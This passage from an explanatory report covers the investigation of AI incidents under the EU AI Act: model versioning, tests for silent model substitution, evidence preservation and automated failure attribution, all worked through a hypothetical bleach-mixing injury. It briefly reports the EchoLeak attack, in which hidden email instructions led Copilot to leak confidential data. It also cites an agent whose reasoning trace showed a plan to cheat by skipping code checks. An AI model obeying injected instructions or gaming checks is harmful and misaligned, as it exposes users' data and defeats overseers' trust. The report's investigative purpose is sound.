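Below the threshold, the modifier has no such duty, and it is unclear whether the original provider does. The Code's glossary includes fine-tuned versions without specifying who did the fine-tuning. The guidelines include only development by the provider or on its behalf, and say that "different considerations" apply to anyone else's changes. The original provider should probably treat the modified version as its own model for reporting purposes. Otherwise, after a small fine-tune by a customer, nobody would have to report as a model provider, even though the original provider did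 nearly all of the training.

It can be unclear who modified a model, because many providers let customers upload examples and then run the training on the provider's servers. The Commission says in a footnote that control over the weights may be an important factor in such cases. A model provider that keeps the fine-tuned weights has a weaker argument that someone else made the change.

The amount of computing power used to fine-tune a model is also a poor guide to whether the fine-tune caused the harm. Even a small fine-tune can be a major cause if it removes the one behaviour that would have prevented the harm, such as warning people about bleach. Ezell and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning on task-specific data can make a model lose memorised information.

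In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) find no objective point at which a modified model becomes a new one. They propose either measuring the change in behaviour directly or predicting it from proxies such as computing power and data. They set no numerical threshold because they regard that as a policy choice. Their most useful measure for investigating an incident compares the two models' answers to individual questions. If the original and the fine-tuned model both recommend mixing the two products, the fine-tuning did not introduce the danger.

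### Version records and silent updates

The Code requires an incident report to name the model involved. A product name is rarely enough, because the weights, filters and prompt behind it can all change. The report should identify the version that ran at the time of the incident, and the best evidence for that is the record of the request.

Published version histories are less reliable. xAI began publishing its prompts after the May episode, but the developer Simon Willison found, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, that the line about political correctness, which xAI blamed for the July posts, was missing from that history. xAI updated the repository by hand, so it did not always match what the bot was running.

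Providers also change models without announcing it. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a cheap way to detect this. Many services can return log probabilities, which show how likely the model considered each possible next token (a word or part of a word). For more than four months, the researchers requested these for a single token every hour from 189 endpoints (the addresses at which services offer a particular model). They compared each run of 24 samples with the next and flagged large shifts. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, run by 7 of the 10 companies in the study.

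These changes are only suspected, because the researchers had no independent record to check them against. One of the companies, Nebius AI, replied that it makes changes regularly but could not share details. The researchers estimate that monitoring costs 14 cents a year, compared with $146 and $332 for two alternatives, so a downstream provider could easily afford to keep such a record before anything goes wrong.

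An alarm of this kind does not show what changed. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists fine-tuning, quantisation (storing the weights less precisely to save money) and system prompt changes among the modifications a deployed model can undergo. An outside tester sees only the outputs, so they can mistake a new prompt for new weights. In May 2025, such a test might have detected that Grok had changed, but it could not have confirmed xAI's explanation.

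### Testing whether a service runs the model it names

A second group of tests compares a service with a known reference copy of the model. These tests matter most when the product gets the model through a reseller or cloud company rather than directly from the provider, since a reseller can save money by secretly using a cheaper model.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat this as a two-sample problem. The tester sends the same prompts to the service and to the reference model, and asks whether the two sets of answers could have come from the same distribution. Their measure, the maximum mean discrepancy, compares how similar answers are within each set with how similar they are across the two sets:

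MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

Here x and x′ are answers from the service, y and y′ are answers from the reference, E denotes an average, and k scores the similarity of two answers. A simple k counts the positions where both answers have the same token. If the distributions are identical, the result is zero apart from sampling noise. To estimate that noise, the tester can shuffle the answers between the two sets many times and recalculate the result each time.

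The test had a median power of 77.4% across a range of distortions with an average of 10 samples per prompt, so in the median case it missed a real difference about 23% of the time. Gao and colleagues then applied it to 31 commercial endpoints serving four of Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. The outputs of 11 endpoints differed from those of Meta's released weights.

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) later found weaknesses in this approach. The same kind of test rarely detected quantised versions of smaller models, with statistical power below 20% and usually close to 5%. The paper also found large differences between copies of the same model at a reputable provider, because different serving software changes the outputs. The test can therefore wrongly flag an honest company.

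*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) proposes a test that needs fewer requests to the service. For each prompt, the tester takes one answer from the service and many from the reference model, then calculates where the service's answer ranks among them. If the service is running the reference model, then over many prompts the ranks should be evenly spread.

Two methods from 2026 have much lower reported error rates. *KBF* (2026) uses the limits of a model's knowledge as a fingerprint. In tests on 16 commercial endpoints from eight model families, it caught all 155 economically relevant substitutions and raised no false alarms in 16 comparisons of a model with itself. With only 16 such comparisons, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 17% at 95% confidence.

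Honest companies run the same model in many different ways. To avoid false alarms, *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) compares a service with that whole range instead of with a single reference distribution. The test met its false-alarm criterion on all 26 ordinary honest endpoints. It also detected when another model answered 10% of requests, using a few hundred requests costing only cents.

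Even a perfect test would not fully settle the legal question, because a statistical difference does not always mean a different model in law. If the model provider quantised the weights, the Commission's guidelines treat the result as the same model, although a good test may flag it as different. A hosting company that quantised the weights would probably fall far below the one-third threshold and so would not become the model's provider. Some of the 11 Llama endpoints that differed may therefore have been serving Meta's model in the legal sense.

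A test in December shows what a service is running at that time, but it is weak evidence of what produced an answer in October unless someone was already monitoring the service. The company may have changed its set-up in between, for example after learning of an injury.

Routers make it even harder to establish which model was involved in an individual case. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) presents a method for estimating, from returned text alone, what share of traffic goes to a model other than the one named. It sends prompts that ask for random output and uses a small pilot to predict how many requests the audit will need. Suppose the estimate for the shopping assistant is 10%. The chance that another model wrote the advice about bleach could still be much higher, because the router may choose a model based on the question. If it sends easy questions to a cheap model and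 classes cleaning questions as easy, that model may answer nearly all of them while handling only a tenth of the total traffic. The tester can get a closer estimate by sending questions like the customer's, but only the router's record of her request can show which model answered it.

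## Obtaining and preserving the evidence

The software supplier holds the router's record, and the model provider doesn't hold much of the other evidence either. In the cleaning-products case, the model provider's servers stored the model's input and output for a time, but never the retailer's original product sheet, the guard model's decision, the text on the customer's screen or any account of what she did next. The model provider has to ask other companies for these records quickly, because routine updates and deletions can destroy them.

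### What to ask for and what each record can settle

| Record | What it can confirm or rule out |
|---|---|
| Full conversation, both as the model produced it and as the user saw it | Whether the model wrote the harmful words, or the scaffold cut or changed its output; whether the user steered the model towards them |
| System prompt in force at the time | Whether an instruction called for the harmful content or left no room for a warning |
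| Retrieved passages, word for word as they entered the input | Whether the model repeated an error in a document or introduced one that no document contained |
| Tool calls and responses | Whether the model requested the harmful action, and whether the tool did what the model requested |
| Model and scaffold versions | Whether this provider's model answered at all, and whether the fault began with an update to the model or to the code around it |
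| Sampling settings, such as temperature, which controls how much chance enters the choice of each word | Whether unusual settings made a rare answer more likely |
| Guard-model decisions, with the score and the threshold | Whether the guard misjudged the answer, flagged it too weakly to block it, or never ran |
| Permissions | Whether the harm required access that the task did not need, and whether a person had to approve the action |
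| What people did with the output | Whether anyone acted on it, and whether they would have done the same without it |

Only a few of these records can rule out the model as a cause: raw output that does not contain the harmful words, a router record showing that another model answered, a tool log showing an action the model never requested, or good evidence that nobody acted on the answer. Most of the other records can only add a further cause. A provider that collects only the sheet and the system prompt will have plenty of material for blaming other companies but none that could clear its own model.

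An investigator needs both the whole document and the passages the model received from it. Search tools usually cut documents into short passages, store them in an index, and give the model only the few that best match the question. Suppose the first page of the sheet called the limescale remover safe on all surfaces and the second page warned against using it with bleach. If the search returned only the first page, comparing the passages with the whole sheet would show that the retailer's information was complete and the search left out the warning.

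The guard model's score is similarly more useful than its verdict. If the guard scored a harmful answer at 0.1 out of 1 for danger, it failed to detect the danger. If it scored the answer at 0.6 and the software supplier had set the product to block only scores above 0.8, the guard detected some danger but the supplier's setting let the answer through. A log that records only "passed" would not distinguish between these cases.

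### From possible causes to records

Ezell and colleagues offer a systematic way to decide which records to collect. They borrow from aviation accident investigation, where a standard scheme traces an accident from a crew's unsafe act back through working conditions and supervision to the organisation. For AI agents, they link system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors to the information that could reveal each.

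System factors, such as training, stay the same across uses of the product, so they can produce a whole class of incidents. Contextual factors, such as the documents supplied, vary with the situation. Cognitive errors are flaws in the agent's observable behavior, which the paper sorts by stage into observation, understanding, decision-making and action execution. The term doesn't imply that the agent has a humanlike mind.

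In the cleaning-products case, errors at different stages could explain the same answer, and each would need a different repair. The model may have overlooked a hazard symbol in the product sheet, which would be an observation error. It may have read the statement that the remover was safe with bleach without connecting it to what its training data contained about chlorine gas, which would be an error of understanding. Or it may have identified the danger but left out the warning to keep to two sentences, which would be a decision-making error.

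A cognitive error is the cause closest to the harm, but in this framework system or contextual factors always lead to it. If the model misunderstood the sheet, the investigator still has to ask whether training left the model too trusting of documents or whether this sheet would have misled almost any model.

The paper's table of records shows which are worth the most effort. User prompts, external information and tool details help identify only contextual factors. Scaffold logs, system documentation and change logs help identify only system factors. The model's reasoning traces, its responses and actions, and log metadata such as times and identifiers help with all three categories. Without the metadata, nobody can match one company's logs to another's. Users who report a problem to OpenAI, for example, can include a conversation ID that lets the company find the right log.

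A reasoning trace, the text in which some models work through a problem before answering, might show directly whether the model considered the chlorine risk. Ezell and colleagues cite a test in which an OpenAI agent's trace showed its plan to cheat by skipping checks on its code. They also cite evidence that traces do not always reflect the reasoning that produced the answer. A mention of chlorine in the trace is therefore good evidence that the model could recognise the danger, but the lack of one is only weak evidence that it could not.

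The paper separates what companies should put in an incident report from what they should keep in case investigators ask for it, mainly because complete logs contain personal data and trade secrets.

| | In the report | Kept for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Redacted logs, or the parts that are not sensitive | Complete inputs and outputs of every component, with times, anonymised user and session identifiers, and location |
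| System | Exact model and system version, links to public documentation, non-sensitive settings | Training details, change logs and, in severe cases, secure access to the scaffold code or the model itself |
| Tools | Each tool's identity, version, functions and access requirements | The actual calls, the data returned, any errors, how the agent gained access, and the tool's state before, during and after use |

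EchoLeak, a flaw that researchers found in the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot, shows how much preserved evidence matters. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that led the model inside Copilot to reveal confidential data. Microsoft fixed the flaw, and public advisories describe what happened. From these, Ezell and colleagues could identify likely factors in all three categories, such as filters in the scaffold that missed the instructions. A model provider would most need to know whether the model had failed to distinguish the hidden commands from the user's requests or had distinguished them and complied anyway, but they could not determine this from the public record.

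The paper's list covers the product in great detail but has no entry for what people did with the output, which is a large gap for tracing harm. This may not matter much for an agent that deletes files, since the agent does the damage itself, but a shopping assistant's answer can lead to injury only through what the customer does with it.

### Logging duties for high-risk systems

The AI Act's firmest rules on records apply to high-risk systems. *Article 12*, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, requires these systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The recorded events must help to identify risks and substantial modifications, support monitoring after release, and let deployers oversee the system's operation. According to the appliedAI Institute's guidance on record-keeping, the Act doesn't specify which data to record, and the choice depends on each system's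 risk assessment and intended purpose.

For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, Article 12 requires logs to record at least the time of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. None of these entries would capture a system prompt or a retrieved passage. A company could meet every specific requirement in Article 12 and still be unable to reconstruct a language model's answer, although the article's general wording about risks arguably requires more.

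The system's provider must keep the logs for at least six months, according to activeMind.legal's *Article 19*, and the European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for deployers. Both duties cover only logs the company controls, and data protection law can shorten the period. Six months is enough for a chlorine injury, which a customer notices within minutes, but it may be too short for a recruitment system that has been rejecting women, because the pattern might take a year to emerge.

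Deployers of high-risk systems must also report a serious incident immediately, which the European Commission's draft guidance interprets as within 24 hours. Under Article 26, they must inform first the provider, then the importer or distributor and the national authorities. If the deployer can't reach the provider, it takes over the provider's reporting duties. But "the provider" here means the provider of the high-risk system, and Article 26 doesn't require anyone to inform the company that made the model inside it.

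Article 73(6) of the EU AI Act protects evidence more directly. A provider may not carry out an investigation that alters the system "in a way which may affect any subsequent evaluation of the causes" before informing the authorities. The European Commission's draft interprets alteration broadly, including software updates and configuration changes to the components involved, overwriting training data, disabling monitoring tools and modifying log files.

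This duty requires only notice, so a provider that has informed the authority may go ahead with the change. That is sensible, since nobody should have to leave a dangerous product running to preserve evidence. But the duty applies only after a report, and a company that doesn't yet know of an injury will carry on with its usual updates. The product may have changed several times before the company has anything to report.

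Most of these duties also will not apply for some time. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), systems for listed uses that are on the market before 2 December 2027 will come under the high-risk requirements only if they are substantially modified after that date, although systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Some products in use in 2028 may therefore never have to keep these logs.

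### Ordinary products, the Code and contracts

These articles impose no duty on the deployer of an ordinary product. Neither the retailer nor the software supplier has to log the conversation, keep the log, tell the model provider about the injury or answer its questions. The AI Act requires the model provider to report the incident but gives it no right to the evidence.

The Code of Practice gives signatories other ways to learn of incidents, but it doesn't close this gap. Under Measure 9.1, in the Future of Life Institute's edition, signatories must look for incidents in police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases. They must also make it easier for downstream companies and users to report incidents, by telling them about any direct reporting channels, such as a web form or an email address. The retailer can choose whether to use such a channel.

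Measure 9.4 requires signatories to keep the relevant information they gather for at least five years from the date of the documentation or of the incident, whichever is later. If the customer's injury happened on 1 October 2026 and the supplier handed over its trace on 1 March 2027, the model provider would have to keep the trace until at least 1 March 2032. The rule applies only to information the provider has collected, so it would not cover a log that the retailer deleted in November 2026 before the provider obtained a copy.

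Because records can vanish in this way, the Code's tenth recital calls for processes that track relevant information before an incident happens. The fifth recital mentions agreements with downstream companies to share information. These agreements give a model provider its strongest influence over an ordinary product, because the provider can make them a condition of access to the model.

A useful contract would require the software supplier to keep a complete trace of each conversation for a fixed period, report any serious harm within about a day of learning of it, suspend deletion on request, and put the same terms in its own contracts with retailers. The last requirement is essential in the cleaning-products case because the model provider has no contract with the retailer. The supplier can store the traces itself and release one only after an incident, so the model provider can examine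 that trace without having access to every customer's conversation.

Contracts have limits. A lawsuit over missing logs takes far longer than the 15 days the Code allows for an initial report of serious harm to health. Cutting off a supplier that refuses to cooperate won't recover the trace. And a company that downloads a model's weights may have agreed to nothing beyond a licence, and the provider can't cut off its access because the model doesn't run on the provider's servers.

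The model provider's own retention policy is often the first obstacle. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years where it detected a violation of its usage policies. A question about cleaning a shower is unlikely to look like a violation, so under such a policy the log would probably be deleted after a month. Some customers have agreements under which the provider keeps nothing. Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping complete logs for an initial period, which should be longer where harm is more likely or more severe, and extending it if an investigation begins. An assistant that gives advice on household chemicals seems a reasonable candidate for the longer period.

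### Standards for what to log

Technical standards could eventually fill in the details that Article 12 leaves open. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging (ISO/IEC FDIS 24970)* describes an international standard that sets out common logging capabilities, requirements and an information model (an agreed structure for recorded events). If two companies structure their records the same way, an investigator can join them without guessing which fields correspond.

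The European counterpart, EN 18229-1, is meant to become a standard companies can follow to show compliance with the AI Act. According to VDE, a German engineering association, its draft covers how to implement logging, how to use risk management to choose which events to log, and what deployers need for their own monitoring. The draft refers to the international standard for guidance. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that neither standard was finished, with the international text at final draft and the European one at the enquiry stage.

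Both texts leave much to the company's risk management. This is reasonable for a standard that has to cover uses as different as lifts and loan decisions, but it means a company that never considered false product data a risk may not log the retrieved passages.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) objects instead that current logging typically focuses on inputs, outputs, times, tool calls, model versions and errors, while many serious failures come from the way people and AI work together. For example, nobody may be sure who is responsible for a decision, a reviewer may approve without looking, or a misunderstanding may go uncorrected. The paper calls the missing information the interaction-trace gap and proposes a minimum record to fill it.

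The argument concerns high-risk systems, but it applies well to the gap in Ezell and colleagues' list. A hospital's log might record that a model recommended a dose and that a doctor clicked "accept" four seconds later. The four-second delay is evidence about whether the doctor checked the dose, but a log of only the model's inputs and outputs would omit it. However, a log of how long each doctor takes to decide can also be used to monitor staff.

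Even good logs are useless if nobody can find them. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, observes that most mid-sized companies have retention policies but often cannot prove that the policies cover their AI systems or that anyone knows how to retrieve the logs. A small retailer that bought its assistant from a supplier is unlikely to be better prepared.

### How evidence goes wrong

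Most lost evidence probably disappears through routine work. When a developer edits the system prompt in a settings page, the new text replaces the old. If the page keeps no history, the developer can only recall the old prompt from memory. The model provider's request log is a better source while it lasts, because it contains the prompt exactly as the model received it. A published prompt history is a poor substitute for the log because it can be incomplete, as the missing line in xAI's prompt repository showed.

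A changed search index can mislead an investigator more than a missing one. After the injury, the retailer rightly corrects the false product sheet, and the search tool rebuilds its index that night. When an investigator enters the customer's question the next morning, the search returns the corrected sheet and the assistant gives a safe answer. The investigator may conclude that the customer misremembered the conversation. If a screenshot preserves the dangerous answer, the investigator may instead conclude that the model invented the advice, because the sheet no longer contains it. The lost evidence would have shown that another company contributed to the harm, so the model provider also has its own interest in preserving it.

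An investigator needs both the full conversation and the input the model received, because summaries can leave out important facts. A support worker who writes "the assistant recommended two cleaners and the customer mixed them" has omitted the most important fact in the case, which is whether the assistant told the customer to mix them. Some scaffolds also summarize automatically, replacing the earlier turns of a long conversation with a short summary to keep the input within the model's limits. Suppose the customer said at the start that she had already sprayed the shower with bleach, and the summary omitted it. Someone reading only the full conversation would then think the model had ignored a clear warning sign, when the remark was missing from the model's input by the time it answered.

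Selective disclosure is harder to detect because every page a company hands over may be genuine. The retailer might send the chat but not the sheet's edit history. The software supplier might send its current guard threshold but not last month's. The model provider may be the only company with the reasoning trace, and it would have a reason to withhold a trace that mentions chlorine. Ezell and colleagues note that developers have poor incentives to share some of what they find.

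The same request passes through more than one company, which is the best protection against incomplete records. The supplier's record of what it sent should match the model provider's record of what it received, so comparing them will reveal a passage missing from only one. Asking for the whole session instead of "relevant" extracts also helps, since the company choosing the extracts has an interest in the outcome.

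If a company's lawyers need time before releasing a file, the company can immediately send the model provider the file's hash, a short code computed from its contents. In practice, any change to the file produces a different hash. When the file arrives later, the provider can compute its hash and compare the two to check that nobody has edited the file since the first hash was computed. A match doesn't show that the file was complete or accurate to begin with.

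### A first-day request list for the cleaning-products case

Suppose the model provider learns of the injury from a newspaper 26 days after the conversation. If it keeps logs for 30 days, it has four days before its own best evidence disappears. The requests should therefore start with whatever is likely to vanish first:

1. The model provider's own engineers suspend deletion for the software supplier's account and find the customer's request. They export the complete input, the raw output, any reasoning trace, the model version, the sampling settings and the result of any filter. They also keep that model version available for later tests.
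2. The software supplier suspends its own deletion and exports the whole session before the next update. The export includes the router's choice, the search query, every passage returned, the system prompt with its change history, the scaffold version and the text that appeared on the customer's screen. The supplier adds a list of what the assistant could do without approval, such as putting products in a basket.
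3. The software supplier also obtains the guard model's version, score and threshold for this answer, from its own logs or from the guard's maker.
4. The retailer copies the product sheet and its edit history, then corrects the sheet the same day. It looks for the source of the false statement and for other conversations in which the assistant recommended the two products together. If there are any, the retailer should warn those customers before doing anything else on this list.
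5. The retailer asks the customer, once she is well enough and only if she agrees, for a screenshot and a short account. The useful questions are which products she used and how much of each, what she read on the labels, and whether she had thought of mixing them before she asked the assistant.
6. Each company lists the records it no longer has, with the date and reason for each loss. The model provider needs this list for its report, because the Code requires signatories to record which information they do not yet have.

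## Reconstructing the chain of events and finding the step that failed

Once the companies have answered these requests, the investigator has several files, each covering part of one conversation. The next job is to join them into a single timeline and identify which component made the run fail, and at which step. Researchers call this identification failure attribution. They have built automated methods for it, which a model provider with thousands of traces to read will want to use. These methods can narrow the search, but they still often pick the wrong step. Even when they are right, they pick only one step, whereas the reporting duty depends on whether the model was among the causes.

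### From a trace to a timeline

To join two companies' records, the investigator should match request identifiers rather than clock times, because clocks on different servers can differ by a few seconds and the whole exchange may take no longer than that. If the identifiers are missing, the investigator may be able to work out the order from the content. For example, an answer that repeats a product sheet must come after the search that returned the sheet.

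Each row of the timeline should give the component that acted, what it received and what it produced. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) records nearly the same information for every step in its collection of failed runs, along with any tool call and its result. It also includes the task, the prompts, the list of tools and the system's code for each run. Investigators lack the input more often than the other entries in a row. Without it, a timeline shows the order of events but not what information each component had when it acted.

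The investigator then links the rows that depend on each other. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) automates this with a language model. The model links tool requests to their results, and retrieved figures to the calculations that use them. It then picks out suspicious steps and follows the links back to their sources and forward to their effects. In one example, a group of agents had to count the films that appeared in two rankings. One agent retrieved the right table at step 12. At step 16 another agent misread it, leaving out the film in tenth place and including the one below, and at step 19 the system answered five instead of six. Following the links back shows that the retrieved table was correct and that the error began when the second agent read it.

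A timeline should also separate events from judgements about them. "The guard model scored the answer 0.3 and passed it" is an event, while "the guard model failed" is a judgement that depends on what the guard was supposed to catch.

### Two definitions of the step that failed

Most of this research looks for the decisive error, which Deng and colleagues define as the earliest erroneous step whose correction would make the run succeed. Suppose a run contains mistakes at steps 3 and 6. If the first mistake caused the second, correcting step 3 would have made the run succeed, so the decisive error is at step 3. If the agent would have made the mistake at step 6 anyway, the run would still have failed after step 3 was corrected, so the decisive error is at step 6.

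Chen and colleagues look instead for the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable:

t* = the smallest t for which every feasible continuation of the run after step t fails

Under this definition, an early mistake does not count as the failed step if a later component can still correct it. Chen and colleagues also assign failures by role. If one agent invents a fact and a verifier whose job is to catch invented facts misses it, they attribute the failure to the verifier.

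The two definitions lead to different conclusions in the cleaning-products case. Correcting the main model's answer would have prevented the injury, so that answer is the decisive error. But the software supplier bought the guard model to catch dangerous answers, so under the rule about roles, the failure is the guard's. That rule is useful to developers, who want to know which check to repair, but it is poorly suited to incident reporting because the original mistake is still a cause when a check misses it. A model provider that adopted the rule could blame nearly every dangerous answer on whichever guard its customers had installed.

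A literal reading of inevitability would place the failure even later, when the customer mixed the products, because she could still have read the label after the guard passed the answer. Chen and colleagues avoid this problem because their runs end with the system's output, and a wrong output is the failure.

The decisive error also has a weakness, because its definition depends on the word "erroneous", which reopens the earlier dispute over whether the model malfunctioned. If the model was right to rely on the sheet, its answer was not an error, and the investigator has to go back to the retrieval step. But retrieval also worked, because it found the relevant sheet. The mistake then lies in the retailer's catalogue, which is outside the run and which the definition does not cover. To apply the definition, an investigator needs a standard for what each component should have done, and the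 trace does not contain one.

### Automated methods and their accuracy

Work on automated failure attribution largely began with Who&When, a 2025 benchmark of failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems, in which several language-model agents share a task. For each of its 184 failed runs, human experts labelled the responsible agent and the decisive error. The benchmark's creators tested three ways of getting a language model to find them:

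- **All-at-once:** the model reads the whole log and names an agent and a step.
- **Step-by-step:** the model sees the log one step at a time and decides at each step whether the decisive error is there. The search stops at the first yes.
- **Binary search:** the model decides which half of the log contains the error, then repeats this with the chosen half until one step remains. A log of 64 steps takes six decisions.

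The best results were 53.5% for the responsible agent and 14.2% for the step.

Finding the failed step was difficult partly because Who&When records what the agents wrote but not the inputs they received. Chen and colleagues judged that in at least 21% of its cases, a developer could not reliably attribute the failure from these logs. They therefore collected 380 complete traces from three agent systems that answered research questions or repaired software, and kept the 220 that ended in failure. Their main method gives a language model, by default OpenAI's GPT-4o, tools to list all the outputs and open the full record of any step. They then withheld parts of the trace to measure how much each part helped with attribution.

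| What the method could use | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Outputs and system information, without inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Outputs and inputs, without system information | 57% | 23% |
| Full trace | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Full trace and the ability to rerun steps | 66.7% | 33.3% |

Full traces raised accuracy in identifying the failed step by about three quarters. This strongly supports the contract terms on complete traces described earlier, since a provider that receives only the chat will identify the failed step less accurately. Even so, the method chose the wrong step in more than two thirds of cases.

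The method did worst on early errors. In Magentic-One, a system in which one agent directs several specialists, it found 52% of the decisive steps in the last third of a run but 8% of those in the first third. Chen and colleagues suggest that early mistakes often stay invisible until something later goes wrong. A false document introduced early in a conversation could be hard to find for the same reason.

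Later methods and models perform much better. *AgenTracer* (2026) trained a small model for this task that beat large general models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro on Who&When by up to 18.18%. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) simply prompted newer models. GPT-5.6 Terra found the right step in 52.4% of the short traces, and Claude Opus 4.8 found it in 39.3% of the long ones. The long-trace scores are consistent with a test set of only 28 runs, where each run counts for 3.6 percentage points, so small differences between models mean little.

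Zheng and colleagues also found that small models contain more information than their answers show. A simple classifier using the internal activations of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model identified the failed step in 47.6% of the short traces. With the best prompt, the model itself identified it in 14.3%.

DeFA's links between steps improved accuracy further. Deng and colleagues report that on all 184 Who&When runs, DeFA identified the responsible agent 72.3% of the time and the failed step 52.7% of the time. On 300 runs from a newer benchmark, *Who&When Pro*, it identified the failed step 80.3% of the time.

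The newer benchmark seems to be much easier. Its builders replayed successful runs up to some point and injected an error. They kept only the errors that turned success into failure, as *ReCast* (2026) explains, so the label does not depend on anyone's interpretation of the log. In Deng and colleagues' tests, three models given the plain all-at-once prompt found the right step in about 70% of these runs, but in less than 18% of the Who&When runs. An injected error is probably easier to spot because it is the only error in a run that was otherwise going well, which is unlikely to be the case for incidents in real products.

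### What the scores support in an injury case

A method can sometimes score well at finding the failed step without reading what happened in the run. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) studied agents that handle airline and retail customer service. Most failures were omissions, in which the agent gave up before finishing the task. The convention is to label the step where the agent gave up as the failed one, and that is usually the last step. On three sets of runs, a rule that always picked the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time.

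Naagarajan and Streif then used replay to check whether each failure had a step that made the goal unreachable. Only 66 of 596 did, and on failures with such a step the last-step rule did little better than chance. They recommend subtracting the accuracy of the best position-only rule from a method's score. Several published methods still clearly outperform that rule on Who&When, so they must be using some information from the content.

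In the cleaning-products case, the answer includes an instruction to mix the products, which can be located in the trace, but no warning. The omission is harder to assign to one step because the main model could have written the warning, the scaffold could have added a standard one, and the guard could have blocked the answer for lacking it. Assigning it requires deciding which component was responsible for making sure the warning was there.

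The benchmarks also test for failed tasks rather than harm. A run fails when an agent gives a wrong answer, leaves a customer's request undone or writes a repair that does not pass its tests, and nobody acts on the output and gets hurt. DeFA's score of 52.7% is therefore not the chance that it would be right about an injury, and none of these methods examines the link between the output and the injury.

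Most of the benchmarks assume that some agent was at fault. When *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) assembled 100 failed runs for testing, it excluded 12 because the agent's behaviour had not caused the failure. That is reasonable for a test of finding agents' errors, but cases like those 12 are the ones a model provider most needs to recognise. *Verifying the Verifiers* addresses the broader question of whether a software engineering failure came from the agent or from a defect in the task. Human annotators agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.929 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce), and the best automated system reached 0.833 against them. The weaker models too often attributed the agent's failures to the task. A provider that used a weaker model to sort incoming incidents could therefore conclude too often that its own model was not at fault.

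People agree less about the exact step than about the agent. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, the annotators' first independent labels had an alpha, a similar measure, of 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports much greater disagreement. Three experts each marked every step they thought had contributed to failure in 289 runs. Of the steps anyone marked, all three experts marked 16.2%, two marked 27.8%, and only one marked 56.1%. Some of the disagreement came from different ideas of a good strategy. One analyst might expect an agent to search the web first, while another sees nothing wrong with writing code first.

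*TRAJDEBUG* (2026) reports higher agreement, with at least two of its three annotators agreeing on the critical error in 98.2% of customer-service runs and 91.9% of software runs. However, two out of three is an easier standard to meet, and these annotators were looking for the one error that mattered most. Experts can apparently often agree on the main error while disagreeing about what else contributed. Those other contributing errors matter more for a reporting duty that covers indirect causes, so an incident file should keep each investigator's list as well as the step they agreed on.

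A component can also go wrong because another one misled it. *LongRCA Bench* (2026), a collection of 1,140 failed runs with human labels, comes with a method that checks whether an error was already present in earlier instructions or first appeared during the run. The same check is useful for documents. In the cleaning-products case, the claim that the remover is safe to combine with bleach came from the sheet. Unless the sheet also recommended combining them, the model added that advice itself.

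All these methods share a limit when they work only from a finished trace. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that reading a finished trace cannot distinguish a cause of failure from something that merely occurred alongside it. In their example, from a collection of attacks on AI agents, replies from outside services carried 84.9% of the successful attacks, but they also carried 84.6% of the attacks that the collection's designers had set up, so the first figure is not evidence that such replies are especially dangerous. Similarly, if nine in ten of a provider's incidents involve a retrieved document, the reason may be that nine in ten of all its conversations do.

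### Where the chain should start

Safety engineers have long argued about event chains. In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson (2011) criticises accident models built on them, partly because choosing the events and the conditions that connect them is subjective. Leveson also argues that the common assumption that accidents come from failed components no longer holds for complex systems of people and technology.

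Both objections apply to the cleaning-products case. The model looks responsible if the chain starts with its answer, the retailer if it starts when someone there wrote the false sheet, and the model provider if it starts with the training that taught the model to trust documents. Each chain could be accurate, and nothing in the trace favours one over the others. There may also be no failed component. The search returned the relevant sheet, the model relied on it, the answer was as short as the system prompt required, and the guard applied the threshold that the supplier had set.

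This is a good reason to distrust claims that a timeline reveals *the* cause, but timelines are still useful. In Leveson's own method of accident analysis, investigators set out the events closest to the accident before they examine the higher levels of control. Investigators can address the subjectivity by stating a stopping rule, which fixes how far back the chain goes. One possible rule is to trace everything that shaped the harmful output back to the last time a company set or changed it.

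Under that rule, the investigator traces the false statement back to the retailer's edit of the sheet, and the short answer back to the supplier's change to the system prompt. The investigator also traces the guard's decision back to its threshold and version, and the model's reliance on documents back to the release of that model version. Another investigator with the same records can apply the rule and check for missing branches.

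Choosing the rule is a judgement, and a different rule may be better if the aim is to prevent the next accident. But once the rule is stated, critics can object to it directly instead of guessing why the account starts where it does. The rule also has to apply to every company alike. A provider that traces the sheet back to an employee at the retailer, but ends the other branch at "the model relied on the sheet", has broken its own rule. Writing the rule down before reading the records makes it harder to apply it unevenly.

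### The timeline for the cleaning-products case

Suppose that all the requests for evidence succeeded. Under the stopping rule above, the timeline might look like this:

| Time (2026) | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 12 March | The model provider releases the model version that later answers | Provider's version record |
| 20 April | The software supplier installs the guard version and sets it to block scores above 0.5 | Supplier's change history |
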